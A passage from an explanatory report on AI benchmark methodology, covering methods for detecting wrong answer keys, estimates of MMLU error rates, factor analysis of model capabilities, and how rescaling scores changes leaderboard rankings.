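Because q lies between 0 and 1, wrong keys can change the gap between two models by at most e. If 5% of the keys are wrong and A matches over 50 more of the correct keys than B, the wrong keys cannot put B ahead. Wrong keys therefore mainly affect the ranking of models whose scores are close.

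Wrong keys also matter more as models improve. Of A's 65 recorded misses, 45 come from wrong keys. A model that scores 40% has 600 recorded misses, and at most 50 of them can come from wrong keys.

*From Small to Large* (2026) measured the effect on a medical benchmark with twelve models. Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 questions: 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 all twelve models had missed, and 60 chosen at random from those all twelve had solved. It wasn't shown which group a question came from or what the models had answered. It answered each question before rating the key. A second reviewer had instructions to defend the key, and an objection stood only if this reviewer rejected the key too.

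Objections held up for 125 questions, including 65 of the 107 that every model had missed and none of the 60 that every model had solved. Only 22 of the 125 keys were plainly wrong, and three were outdated. The other 100 questions had an equally defensible second answer or were ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Removing the 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points and left the models in the same order, except for two DeepSeek models that had been tied.

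### Comparing a rising curve with a falling one

Land and Bikel look for wrong keys in the response matrix. Normally, stronger models are more likely to choose the answer in the key. If the key is wrong, strong models tend to choose the correct answer and lose the point, while weaker models still match the key some of the time. The probability of matching the key then falls as ability rises.

Their data cover seven benchmarks. Three are ordinary multiple-choice tests: GPQA Diamond, the strictest selection of GPQA's science questions, and multiple-choice versions of MATH and GSM8K. The other four are preference benchmarks, where each item has a prompt with two or more responses and the key marks the best one. Land and Bikel set aside the items that every text-generating model answered alike, and 137 more on which the most common answer was tied or invalid, leaving 19,164 of the 20,986 items.

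They first estimated the abilities of the 114 models from 16,300 items on which models that did well elsewhere in the same part of the benchmark also tended to do well. They then held these abilities fixed and fitted every item twice with the four-parameter equation. In one fit they forced the upper limit d to 1, so the curve could only rise from the lower limit c toward 1. In the other they forced d to 0, so it could only fall from c toward 0. For each fit they calculated ℓ, the average log-likelihood per model, and took the difference:

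Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

A positive value means that the falling curve fits better. Suppose four of the five weaker models in a group of ten match the key, but none of the five stronger ones do. A falling curve can give the weaker models a probability of 0.8 and the stronger ones a probability near 0, for an average log-likelihood of about −0.25. A rising curve fits best when it is flat at 0.4, which gives about −0.67. The difference is +0.42, so the item goes on the list for review. On a hard item with a correct key, the weaker models guess and the stronger ones do better, so the rising curve fits better.

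Fitting d freely and looking for low values is simpler but works less well. Nearly two thirds of the items had an estimated d above 0.999 and 151 had one below 0.001, so d can't rank the items within either group. A free fit can also stop at a poor solution. On one RewardBench 2 item with a wrong key, it gave d = 0.73, although a falling curve fit the answers better.

Land and Bikel compared their ranking with several others. The first results column excludes debatable items, while the second counts them as faulty. The second column covers the top 874 items because 874 items had a positive Δℓ.

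| Ranking method | Wrong keys in the top 200 | Wrong or debatable in the top 874 |
|---|---|---|
| Rising against falling curve | 95.0% | 81.0% |
| Misses by the ten strongest models | 91.5% | 78.6% |
| Classifier trained on the four item parameters | 90.0% | 74.0% |
| Ordinary four-parameter fit, lowest d first | 89.5% | 74.0% |
| Misses by all models | 73.5% | 66.2% |
| Two-parameter fit, lowest discrimination first | 72.5% | 70.9% |

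Counting how many of the ten strongest models miss each item works almost as well as the new method, with a difference of seven items in the top 200. Most of the useful signal is disagreement between the answer key and the best models, so a maintainer without a statistics program could get most of the benefit from a spreadsheet. The simple count may even be preferable when there are few models. When Land and Bikel kept only seven of the 114 models, their method's precision in the top 100 fell from 98% to 71%, compared with 75% for plain disagreement. With 57 models, their method's precision was still 97%.

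All these percentages measure agreement with GPT-5.4, which judged whether each key was correct. It received up to three justifications by strong models for the answer in the key and up to three for the main alternative. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, but leaving its answers out of the fit hardly changed the ranking. This check doesn't rule out errors that strong models share, which could cause the method to flag a correct key and GPT-5.4 to judge it wrong. Land and Bikel read every item with Δℓ above 0.05 themselves, except those in GPQA. They found that GPT-5.4 detected many errors accurately but sometimes accepted a key when the item was debatable.

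The method also misses many faults. GPT-5.4 rated 3% of the unflagged items wrong or debatable. With about 18,300 unflagged items, that is roughly 550, compared with about 710 that the method found. The fit also excluded the 27 items on which every text-generating model rejected the key's answer. Land and Bikel inspected these separately and judged 22 keys wrong and the other five items debatable. A maintainer should check such items before fitting anything.

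### Where the errors came from

The most common cause was a mechanical rule for choosing the correct response. For example, RM-Bench's hard chat items pair a short response that is supposed to be correct with a long one that contains a planted mistake, to test whether a model rates style above substance. In one item, the user asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The response marked correct is a single sentence restating the task, while the other contains working code. The method flagged 32% of the fitted items in this part of RM-Bench.

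A second cause was inherited errors, as in the problem about the hawk. One GSM8K question is how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The correct answer is 240, but the key gives 150, apparently because its reasoning has one neighbour eating only one apple a day. The multiple-choice version keeps 150 as the answer and doesn't include 240 among the options.

Other items had no single best answer. All the flagged MATH items had two options that were the same answer in different notation. Automated checks had removed many such duplicates but missed cases such as "20" and "20%".

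Wrong keys can also provide evidence about the models that match them. Land and Bikel's data include six reward models, which score responses for use in training other models. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the keys that the method flagged as wrong in the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers, which makes it a real counterpart to model B in the example above. Its training data may have included the benchmark's labels, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks. The answers alone can't show which, but either would make its high leaderboard score less informative.

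### Items that don't go along with the rest

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, March 2026) describes a method that compares items with one another and needs no ability estimates. For each pair of items, the method finds the non-decreasing function of the score on one that best predicts the score on the other, and calculates the share of variance it explains. It makes the result negative if models that get one item right tend to get the other wrong. For items scored only right or wrong, the result is roughly the squared correlation with the correlation's original sign, so correlations of 0.5 and −0.5 become 0.25 and −0.25. An item's coefficient is the average over all its pairs, and reviewers check the items with the lowest coefficients first.

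Hardy and colleagues tested the coefficient on benchmarks with known bad items. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen bad item comes before a randomly chosen good one in the review queue. A random order would give 0.5.

| Ranking method | High-school mathematics | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| New coefficient | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| Average plain correlation with other items | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
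| Two-parameter discrimination | 0.711 | 0.873 | 0.837 |

The new coefficient clearly beat discrimination on the mathematics benchmark, but had little or no advantage over plain correlation on any of the three benchmarks. It was still among the best methods on random samples of 50 models and 200 items, so it is a good option when few models have been tested. However, the lists of known bad items come partly from earlier statistical screening. If that screening missed bad items that look statistically normal, they are counted here as good, and the results somewhat overstate how well similar methods work.

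These probabilities aren't comparable with Land and Bikel's percentages. When only a few items in a hundred are bad, a queue can put most bad items ahead of most good ones and still have many good items near the top.

### How many MMLU keys are wrong

People noticed errors in MMLU long before these methods appeared. A forum post, *Broken Benchmark MMLU*, passed on the video channel AI Explained's reports of missing context and wrong answers. A commenter, Dan H, guessed that 1–2% of MMLU's labels were wrong, compared with roughly 10% in most multiple-choice datasets built with paid crowdworkers.

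Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had people check a sample and estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error. The annotators looked for each question's original source and, if they found the same question with the same options, compared the key with the source's answer. They also recorded questions with no correct option, so the 6.49% covers more than wrong keys. A perfect model that lost the point on every faulty question would score about 93.5%. The best reported MMLU score is 94%, so the remaining differences between the top models' scores may have little to do with knowledge. Correcting the errors also changed the ranking of models.

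Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used current models to flag questions whose answer keys might be wrong. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes their preprint of December 1. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and examined the 69 on which all twelve agreed on an answer that differed from the key. They resolved 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in all 63. The models' shared answer was right in 61. In the other two, either no option was fully correct or experts chose a different one.

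In one question, someone in the United States buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, both US net exports and GDP fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. That is correct, because an import adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

But requiring all the models to give the same answer misses most errors. The same questions included 85 keys that Gema and colleagues had already corrected, and all twelve models gave the same answer, different from the original key, for only 34 of them. For the other 51, at least one model chose the original key's answer or the models split among the other options.

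The overlap gives a rough estimate of the total number of wrong keys. The earlier human review had caught 34 of the 63 errors that the models exposed, or 54%. If it caught the same share of all wrong keys, its 85 corrections imply about 157 wrong keys, or 2.9% of the 5,406 questions. Errors that are easy for people to find are probably also easy to find with models, so the human review probably caught a smaller share of the errors that the models did not expose, and the total is probably higher than 157. Dan H's guess was therefore probably too low, but not by much if it referred only to wrong keys.

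### Tests that serve as the answer key

Programming benchmarks usually use automated tests instead of an answer key. A faulty test may reject correct work, like the Harbor test that required log messages the task didn't mention, or it may accept wrong code. Rejecting correct work lowers the attainable score, while accepting wrong code inflates scores and can hide a model's weaknesses.

Tests that accept wrong solutions seem to be common. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites EvalPlus, a project that generated many extra inputs for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. These inputs exposed wrong solutions that the original tests had accepted. Land and Bikel found resulting errors in a later benchmark that relied on tests of this kind. For example, one problem asks for JavaScript code that returns two counts, but the benchmark's preferred solution puts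 them in round brackets, which returns only the second.

SWE-bench is a more realistic test, in which models fix reported problems in existing software projects. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* also cites a finding that many fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests behave differently from the reference solution. The benchmark's best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 problems that human reviewers screened. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI nonetheless said in February 2026 that this version had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

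Statistical screening is less helpful with such faults. If a test requires something the instructions don't mention, weak and strong models fail alike, so the response matrix looks the same as for a very hard problem. Somebody has to read the failed attempts. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* reduces this work with a language model. The model receives the question, the official answer and several attempts, and writes a short justification if it flags the item as invalid. Experts then review its judgments.

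### When strong models share a mistake

Strong models may also reject a correct key because they all make the same mistake. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites a comparison of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. This rate was even higher when both models were accurate overall. Agreement among ten strong models is therefore much weaker evidence of a wrong key than agreement among ten independent experts.

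The share of alarms that are real depends on how hard the benchmark is. Suppose 3% of the keys are wrong and a group of models unanimously prefers another option on 40% of those items, as in the MMLU comparison. On an easy benchmark, the models might agree on the same wrong option for 0.1% of the correctly keyed items, and about 93% of the alarms would be real. On a harder benchmark, they might do so for 5% of those items, and only 20% of the alarms would be real.

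Medical questions show how large this difference can be. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined questions on which all eight candidate answers agreed. On MedQA, a widely used medical test, 13.4% of these unanimous answers were marked wrong. On the much harder MedXpertQA, 79.0% were, and most of those keys are probably not wrong. Even in the medical audit by *From Small to Large*, the objection to the key held up in only 59 of the 94 cases where no model matched the key and at least eight agreed on another answer.

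Adding more models won't settle such cases, but outside evidence can help. When *Unanimously Wrong* repeated the questions with retrieved documents that contradicted the shared answer, the models abandoned 14.0–26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3–5.5% of the right ones. The difference is useful for deciding which items to check first, although the models kept most of the wrong answers.

Land and Bikel tested this weakness on GPQA Diamond. Experts wrote its questions, and the builders accepted each one only after two other experts had answered it correctly. The method flagged six of the 165 items that entered the fit, one of them in the top 200. On these items, weak models answered almost at random while strong ones converged on a plausible wrong option, so the curve fell just as it does for a wrong key. Land and Bikel counted all six as false alarms because they assumed that GPQA's keys were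 correct, but that assumption may not hold for every item. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a manual check of three suspicious GPQA Diamond items. The check found independent evidence that the key was wrong in one item, that the question was ambiguous in another, and that an option appeared twice in the third.

### When sound items look broken

A sound item can also stand out because it tests something that most of the benchmark doesn't. Suppose a benchmark has 90 items on recalling facts and 10 on multi-step reasoning, all with correct keys. Items of the same kind correlate at 0.3, and items of different kinds correlate at 0.05. If the new coefficient equals the squared correlation, its average over an item's pairs with the other 99 items is 0.081 for each recall item and 0.010 for each reasoning item. The ten reasoning items therefore come first in the review queue.

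A maintainer who deleted the lowest tenth of items would remove every reasoning item and none of the errors. The remaining items would correlate more strongly with one another, so the usual statistics would improve even though the benchmark had lost the items that made it broader than a quiz.

Hardy and colleagues warn that their coefficient may flag too many items when a benchmark measures several abilities, and suggest applying it within topics. In the example, this gives every item a coefficient of 0.09, and an item with a wrong key would stand out from others of its kind. This approach requires knowing the kinds in advance, and a topic label such as "physics" may still cover both recall and reasoning.

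Land and Bikel likewise treat their list as a queue for review, not a set of corrections. Automatically replacing keys with the models' shared answer would have corrected 61 of the 63 MMLU errors that Yue and Vance confirmed. But on a test like MedXpertQA, the same policy would probably add many of the models' own mistakes to the key. Later screening would be unlikely to find them, because the strongest models would then agree with the key.

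## Whether the items measure one ability or several

A topic label such as "physics" may cover several abilities, and several labels may cover the same one. If every model that is good at law is equally good at chemistry, the response matrix gives no evidence that the two are separate abilities. A dimension, or latent factor, is one of the separate abilities needed to explain the pattern of answers. If a benchmark has one dimension, two models with the same total score are alike in what it measures, apart from luck, but if it has several, they may have opposite strengths.

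### Finding dimensions in a table of scores

The simplest evidence is the correlation between tasks. Kearns's Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), compared 4,395 open-weight models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of puzzles and reasoning problems that were difficult for earlier language models. The rank correlations averaged 0.64. The correlation was 0.93 between two tasks about recalling details from lists, but only 0.11 between judging statements about sport and solving puzzles about liars. Xie and colleagues found correlations from 0.489 to 0.991 between pairs of MMLU subjects.

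Nineteen tasks give 171 pairwise correlations, which principal component analysis (PCA) summarizes. PCA finds the weighted sum of task scores that varies most between models, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

The first principal component can be large even when tasks measure two distinct abilities, and the difference between the abilities then appears in the second component. In an example with six tasks, three test mathematics and three test factual knowledge, with each score rescaled to a variance of 1. Tasks of the same kind correlate at 0.8 and tasks of different kinds at 0.6. The first component is then an average of all six tasks, with a variance of 1 + 2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 4.4, or 73% of the total of 6. The second is mathematics minus knowledge, with a variance of 1 + 2 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.6 =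 0.8, or 13%. If all the correlations were 0.8, the first component would account for 83% and each of the others for about 3%.

To decide which components to keep, researchers often use parallel analysis, which compares them with the components of random data of the same size. On BBH this method gave five. It still leaves room for judgment, since with thousands of test takers even trivial patterns stand out from chance. In *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt*, Briggs ran it on 20 reading questions answered by 4,493 students and got seven factors or three components, although the first was much larger than the rest. Briggs notes that such a result can be read as support for one dimension or several.

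Factor analysis goes further than PCA by separating what tasks share from what is peculiar to each one. It models a task score x as

x = l₁f₁ + l₂f₂ + … + e

where the f's are the factors, the l's are loadings that give each factor's influence on the task, and e is an error specific to that task, such as the effect of a confusing instruction. If two tasks load 0.9 and 0.8 on one factor and share nothing else, they correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The factor explains 81% of the variance of the first and 64% of the second. As Kearns explains, PCA in effect assumes that e is zero, so the quirks of a single task can leak into the estimated abilities.

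For single items, item response theory can do the same job with more than one ability. The most common version is

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)

where d is the item's easiness. In this version, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other. With both a's equal to 1 and d equal to 0, a model with abilities of 2 and −1 has the same 73% chance as a model with 0.5 and 0.5. Briggs also describes an alternative that multiplies the separate chances for each ability, which would give these two models 24% and 39%. That is more realistic for a tax question that requires both a rule and a calculation, since skill in arithmetic can't replace a rule that the model doesn't know.

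### Letting the data form the dimensions or fixing them first

An exploratory analysis allows every task to load on every factor and estimates the loadings from the data. The loadings aren't unique, because rotating the factors changes them without changing the predicted answers. For the six tasks above, the factors "mathematics" and "knowledge" fit as well as "overall level" and "mathematics minus knowledge". Researchers usually choose a rotation in which each task loads mainly on one factor, then name each factor after its tasks. The names are interpretations, and each factor's share of the variance also depends on the rotation.

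In a confirmatory analysis, researchers decide beforehand which tasks may load on which factor, set the other loadings to zero and check whether the structure fits, so the analysis can prove a theory wrong. Kearns describes an earlier exploratory analysis and an earlier confirmatory one. Burnell and colleagues explored the results of 29 models on 34 HELM tasks and found three factors, which they called language modeling, reasoning and comprehension, though the fit was poor. Ilić and Gignac took their factors from a theory of human abilities and tested them on 591 models, but that structure didn't fit. They settled on a general factor, which influences every test and accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and a smaller factor for language and specialist knowledge. Since they reached this structure only after the first had failed, it needs a test on new data.

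Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, analyzed 29 models' answers to 428 items from Humanity's Last Exam. Their main evidence for a single factor is a value of 0.998 for McDonald's omega, a measure of how much of the variance belongs to a general factor. But they calculated it from the discriminations of a one-ability model, which assumes a single factor and so can't test for one. With 428 items, the formula gives 0.993 even if every item loads only 0.5. They also report that, after removing the general factor, items from the same field correlated no more than items from different fields. That is a fairer test, although 29 models are few for finding weak patterns.

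### Two abilities in MMLU that nearly coincide

Paquin and Jain tested a structure fixed in advance, the MMLU designers' division into STEM and other subjects. They estimated two abilities for each of 1,000 models, one for STEM and one for the other subjects, and let each item depend on only one of them. The estimated correlation between the abilities was 0.965. A separate check, which compared scores on equally long sets of items and corrected for noise, gave 0.977.

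To test whether the second ability improves predictions, they hid 5% of the response matrix, or 703,696 answers, and fitted both versions to the rest. The two-ability version predicted the hidden answers better by 243.6 units of log-likelihood, about eight standard errors. This raises the probability assigned to the models' actual answers by only about 0.035% on average. The second ability is detectable because the matrix is so large, but it rarely changes a prediction.

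Whether MMLU items measure one ability or several matters more for some models than for others. Ability in STEM and ability in other subjects have a correlation of 0.965, so predicting one from the other gives a typical error of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The two estimates differed by no more than that for 83.5% of the models. Qwen2-72B, however, was 0.88 standard deviations stronger in STEM than in other subjects, and the other models with a large gap in this direction also tended to be tuned for reasoning. The MMLU totals of these models understate how well they do in STEM.

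### Whether MMLU mainly measures factual retrieval

Paquin and Jain go further and conclude that the MMLU total primarily measures how well a model retrieves facts rather than how well it reasons. The two abilities only weakly support this, because they are almost identical and because STEM isn't the same as reasoning. Paquin and Jain acknowledge that college biology, a STEM subject, requires a lot of recall, while formal logic counts as non-STEM but requires chains of inference.

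They also tried to predict each item's difficulty from nine features of the question text, including word rarity, the share of names, sentence complexity and the depth of reasoning the question seems to require. Together, these features explained 3.57% of the variation in difficulty. On held-out items, they explained 7.3% within STEM and 3.6% outside it. A neural network given the whole question and its options explained 12.7%, and the subject alone explained 13.5%. Most of what makes an MMLU item difficult therefore can't be predicted from its text, so features of the text can't establish which ability the item mainly requires.

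Only the share of names clearly affected difficulty differently in STEM and non-STEM questions under the strictest statistical test. STEM questions with more names were harder, but there was no such effect in other subjects. Paquin and Jain suggest that names add constraints to a STEM problem but serve as cues for recall elsewhere. This is plausible, but a correlation between names and difficulty doesn't show how a model found the answer. Their measure of reasoning depth is also doubtful, because in MATH it didn't track the human-assigned difficulty levels after they accounted for question length.

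They also argue that stronger models lose more accuracy as reasoning depth increases. Their first analysis found a correlation of −0.77 between ability and sensitivity to depth, but simulated data without any such effect gave −0.90, because weak models are already close to guessing and have little accuracy left to lose. After they included guessing in the equation, the effect was small. For a model one unit above average ability, one standard deviation of extra depth lowers a 50% chance of a correct answer to about 48%, beyond the loss for an average model. They estimated this only for STEM items, so it isn't evidence about most of the benchmark.

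They cite better evidence from the MMLU-Pro paper, in which asking models to reason step by step didn't improve their MMLU scores, and sometimes lowered them, but greatly improved their MMLU-Pro scores. This experiment directly tests whether written reasoning helps, because it compares the same models with and without it. MMLU may well be mostly a test of knowledge, but the near-identical abilities and the text features are weak evidence for that.

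Paquin and Jain warn that a model chosen for its high MMLU total may not be among the best in STEM. Of the 50 models with the highest totals, 11 (22%) were not in the top 50 in STEM, while only four were missing from the top 50 in the other subjects. But STEM has fewer items, so chance affects its ranking more. When Paquin and Jain replaced the STEM items with the same number of random ones, 14.4% of the top 50 dropped out. When they used random groups of 19 whole subjects, 22.4% did. STEM therefore differs from the total about as much as a random group of 19 subjects does.

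Some of the displaced models may not be worse at STEM. Among seven pairs of duplicate models with nearly equal totals, the two copies in a pair ranked up to 23 places apart on STEM. Paquin and Jain accept that the 22% isn't independent evidence of a separate STEM ability, and present it as a problem for people who choose models by total score. It is a problem for them whatever causes it. Someone who needs a model for chemistry or engineering should look at the STEM score, but shouldn't read much into a difference of ten places.

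### How much of the common factor is model size

The common factor in such data could be model size, since larger models tend to do better on almost everything. Kearns fitted an ordinary factor analysis with five factors to the BBH scores. The largest factor, which Kearns calls a proxy for size, accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share, and 15 of the 19 tasks loaded most heavily on it.

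Model size explained 47% of the variation in this factor. Scale may also account for some of the rest, because the analysis measured size only by the number of parameters, not by the amount of training text or computing power. After Kearns removed what size predicted from each task score, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so the tasks still had much in common.

Researchers who study scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from the resources that went into it, have their own way of estimating abilities. According to Kearns, Ruan and colleagues (2024) applied PCA to the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks and treated the first three components as capabilities. They call the result an observational scaling law because it starts from observed scores. For each family of models, it relates the capabilities s to the computing power c that went into training,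 and then uses them to predict the score b on another task:

s ≈ t log c + v

b ≈ σ(β · s + α)

The values of t and v are specific to the family. Ruan and colleagues predicted the results of stronger models from those of weaker ones more accurately than laws based only on computing power or size did.

Kearns's structured capabilities model combines this idea with factor analysis. A model's size influences its capabilities, but each capability can be higher or lower than size predicts. These capabilities influence the task scores, and each task has its own error. Kearns also transformed the scores so that they follow an S-shaped curve that starts at the guessing rate.

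The table compares the approaches on BBH. For the last column, Kearns left out one task at a time, estimated the capabilities from the other 18, and used the lower 80% of scores on the left-out task to predict the top 20%. The numbers are average squared errors on the transformed scale.

| Approach | Uses size to estimate capabilities | Separate error for each task | Largest factor or component | Prediction error |
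|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factor analysis | Yes, if size is added; here no | Yes | 72% of shared variance | – |
| Observational scaling law | No | No | At least 73% of all variance | 1.47 |
| Structured capabilities | Yes | Yes | 41% of shared variance | 1.16 |
| Size alone | – | – | – | 3.56 |

The structured model had a smaller error than the observational scaling law on 12 of the 19 tasks. But the difference in average error wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from one task about the order of events. Both methods predicted clearly better than model size alone, so a model's scores on other tasks contain information that its size doesn't.

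The evidence on fit is also mixed. Among the versions with an S-shaped curve, the one without size reproduced the correlations between tasks slightly better, with a comparative fit index of 0.984 against 0.978 for the one with size (1 is a perfect fit). The version with size did better on the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which weigh the likelihood of the data against the number of parameters. This is expected if knowing a model's size helps to predict its scores.

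Kearns's results don't support the paper's conclusion that including size reveals the general factor to be an illusion. The S-curve version without size had already split the dominant factor into three, with 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance. Adding size changed only the second share, from 37% to 36%, so the split came with the change to an S-shaped curve, not the addition of size. Size also still explained between 38% and 55% of the variation in each of the three factors.

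### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index makes the practical case for a single dimension. Developers test their models on different benchmarks, and a benchmark that separated the models of 2023 may be too easy for those of 2026, so a plain average would often compare results from different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, stitches the results together with the same kind of curve that IRT uses for items:

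expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the steepness of the benchmark's curve. As with IRT, the scale can compare models that took different tests, as long as results from other models connect those tests. Epoch AI requires at least four results for each model. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and warns that a highly specialized model may score low despite being very good in its field.

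There is good evidence that a single number captures much of what benchmarks measure. The median rank correlation between benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection is 0.79 within a category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between categories. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks, although this is partly circular because the index summarizes those same benchmarks.

A single capability still doesn't explain all the variation in benchmark scores. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component of the scores explained about half the variance and had positive weights on all the benchmarks listed for it. The second component, which was of borderline statistical significance, was high for models that were good at operating computers and at long tasks but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models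 with the highest values were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Many models had no results on many benchmarks, so the analysis filled the gaps using the scores of similar models, which may have made the data look more regular than they are.

A September 2026 version of the index uses four axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. It also includes groups of people as test takers. Most people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles in benchmarks such as ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on GPQA, while many models do the opposite, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both. The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis did.

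The need for more than one axis is more certain than the choice of these four. Only 6% of the possible results were available, about six for each test taker, and repeated runs at first produced different sets of axes. The runs agreed only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on earlier ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

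The units of such scales also depend on assumptions. Epoch AI calls its scale linear, so a gain of ten points should in theory be equally impressive at 100 and at 140. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine these intervals. It compares them to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase as going from 85 to 100. This hardly matters for deciding which of two models is ahead, but it matters more for claims that progress is speeding up, because those claims compare the sizes of gains at different points on the scale.

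### What else can produce a common factor

A strong common factor may come from the sample of models. Two abilities can be uncorrelated within each generation of models but strongly correlated when the generations are pooled. If both abilities have a standard deviation of 1 within each generation, and the newer generation averages four points higher on both, they correlate at 0.8 in a sample with equal numbers of old and new models. Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own data. Its results for one benchmark run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test.

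The near-copies among open-weight models reduce the variety further. Xie and colleagues report that about 98% of their models were community variants, and the models in Paquin and Jain's study came from only 50 combinations of model family and size. If nearly all members of a family inherit the same mix of strengths, testing thousands of models can't show how far two abilities could diverge in a model with different training.

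Training can also link abilities. Hardy and colleagues suggest that a single ability dominates because language models all begin by learning to predict text from the internet. If so, the common factor comes from this shared training, and models trained mainly in other ways might not have it.

Epoch AI contrasts two explanations for highly correlated scores, "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. The Claudiness component is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since it matches Anthropic's focus on coding and long tasks. The large sums that developers spend on specialized training data also suggest that improvements in one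 field don't automatically carry over to others.

Training models to improve one ability and measuring what happens to the others would help show whether the items measure one ability or several. Testing something the models haven't practiced would also help, but this is difficult because outsiders rarely know what was in the training data. More correlations from the same models won't settle the question. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks on which leading models do badly attract more attention, so the available tests aren't a neutral sample.

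A correlation near 1 between two abilities means that they have risen and fallen together in the models tested so far, but they could still be different abilities. If a developer trained a model intensively on law and neglected chemistry, the model's scores in the two subjects could differ widely, yet adding it to thousands of earlier models would barely change the correlation.

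## Combining different tasks into one ranking

A model trained heavily on law and little on chemistry will beat some rivals on one task and lose to them on the other. To rank these models, a suite needs a rule for how many points in law make up for a point lost in chemistry. This is easier in MMLU, where every subject score is the percentage of four-option questions answered correctly. Other suites mix multiple-choice accuracy, where guessing among four options earns 25%, with scores on written answers, where guessing earns almost nothing, or with game scores that have no upper limit.

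### Averages and the scales behind them

The plain mean counts a point on one task as much as a point on any other, so the tasks on which scores differ most have the most influence on the ranking. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case, a set of 46 Atari games. Researchers express a program's score relative to a human player's, and on a few games, such as Atlantis, programs score orders of magnitude higher than people, so those games dominate the mean. Many researchers therefore report the median, which is the result on the middle game, but the mean and the median rank the programs differently.

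A common remedy is to rescale each task before averaging:

rescaled score = (raw − low) / (high − low)

A model at the low mark gets 0 and one at the high mark gets 1 (or 100, as a percentage). Someone has to choose both marks. Suppose task 1 has four-option questions and task 2 requires written answers. Model A scores 85% and 50%, and model B scores 75% and 58%.

| Marks | Low and high, task 1 | Low and high, task 2 | A's mean | B's mean |
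|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw scores) | – | – | 67.5 | 66.5 |
| Guessing and a perfect score | 25, 100 | 0, 100 | 65.0 | 62.3 |
| Worst and best score on the leaderboard | 45, 95 | 40, 60 | 65.0 | 75.0 |
| The same, after a weak model joins | 45, 95 | 0, 60 | 81.7 | 78.3 |

A leads with the first two scales, B leads with the third, and A leads again once a new model scores 0% on task 2. Subtracting the low mark lowers every model's score equally, so only the distance between the high and low marks affects the order. Each raw point on a task adds 1/(high − low) to the rescaled score, so rescaling effectively weights the tasks. A is 10 points ahead on task 1 and 8 behind on task 2, so it leads whenever task 1's range is less than 1.25 times as wide as task 2's.

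Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* explains that the Open LLM Leaderboard rescales scores so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect score gets 100. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest with success rate g, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)g. Solving for k gives (accuracy − g)/(1 − g), which is the rescaled score as a fraction. Real models rarely guess at random, but the score can still be read as a rough estimate of the share of questions a model knows, and it doesn't depend on which other models are ranked. A scale set by the worst and best models' scores has neither advantage.

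### Uncertainty in a rescaled average

Longjohn and colleagues tried rescaling on VTAB, a suite of 19 image-recognition tasks with 16 models on its leaderboard. For each task, they used the lowest and highest scores in their bootstrap samples as the reference points. By average accuracy, Sup-Rotation-100% led Sup-Exemplar-100% 68.0 to 67.6. After rescaling, Sup-Exemplar-100% led 89.5 to 88.4.

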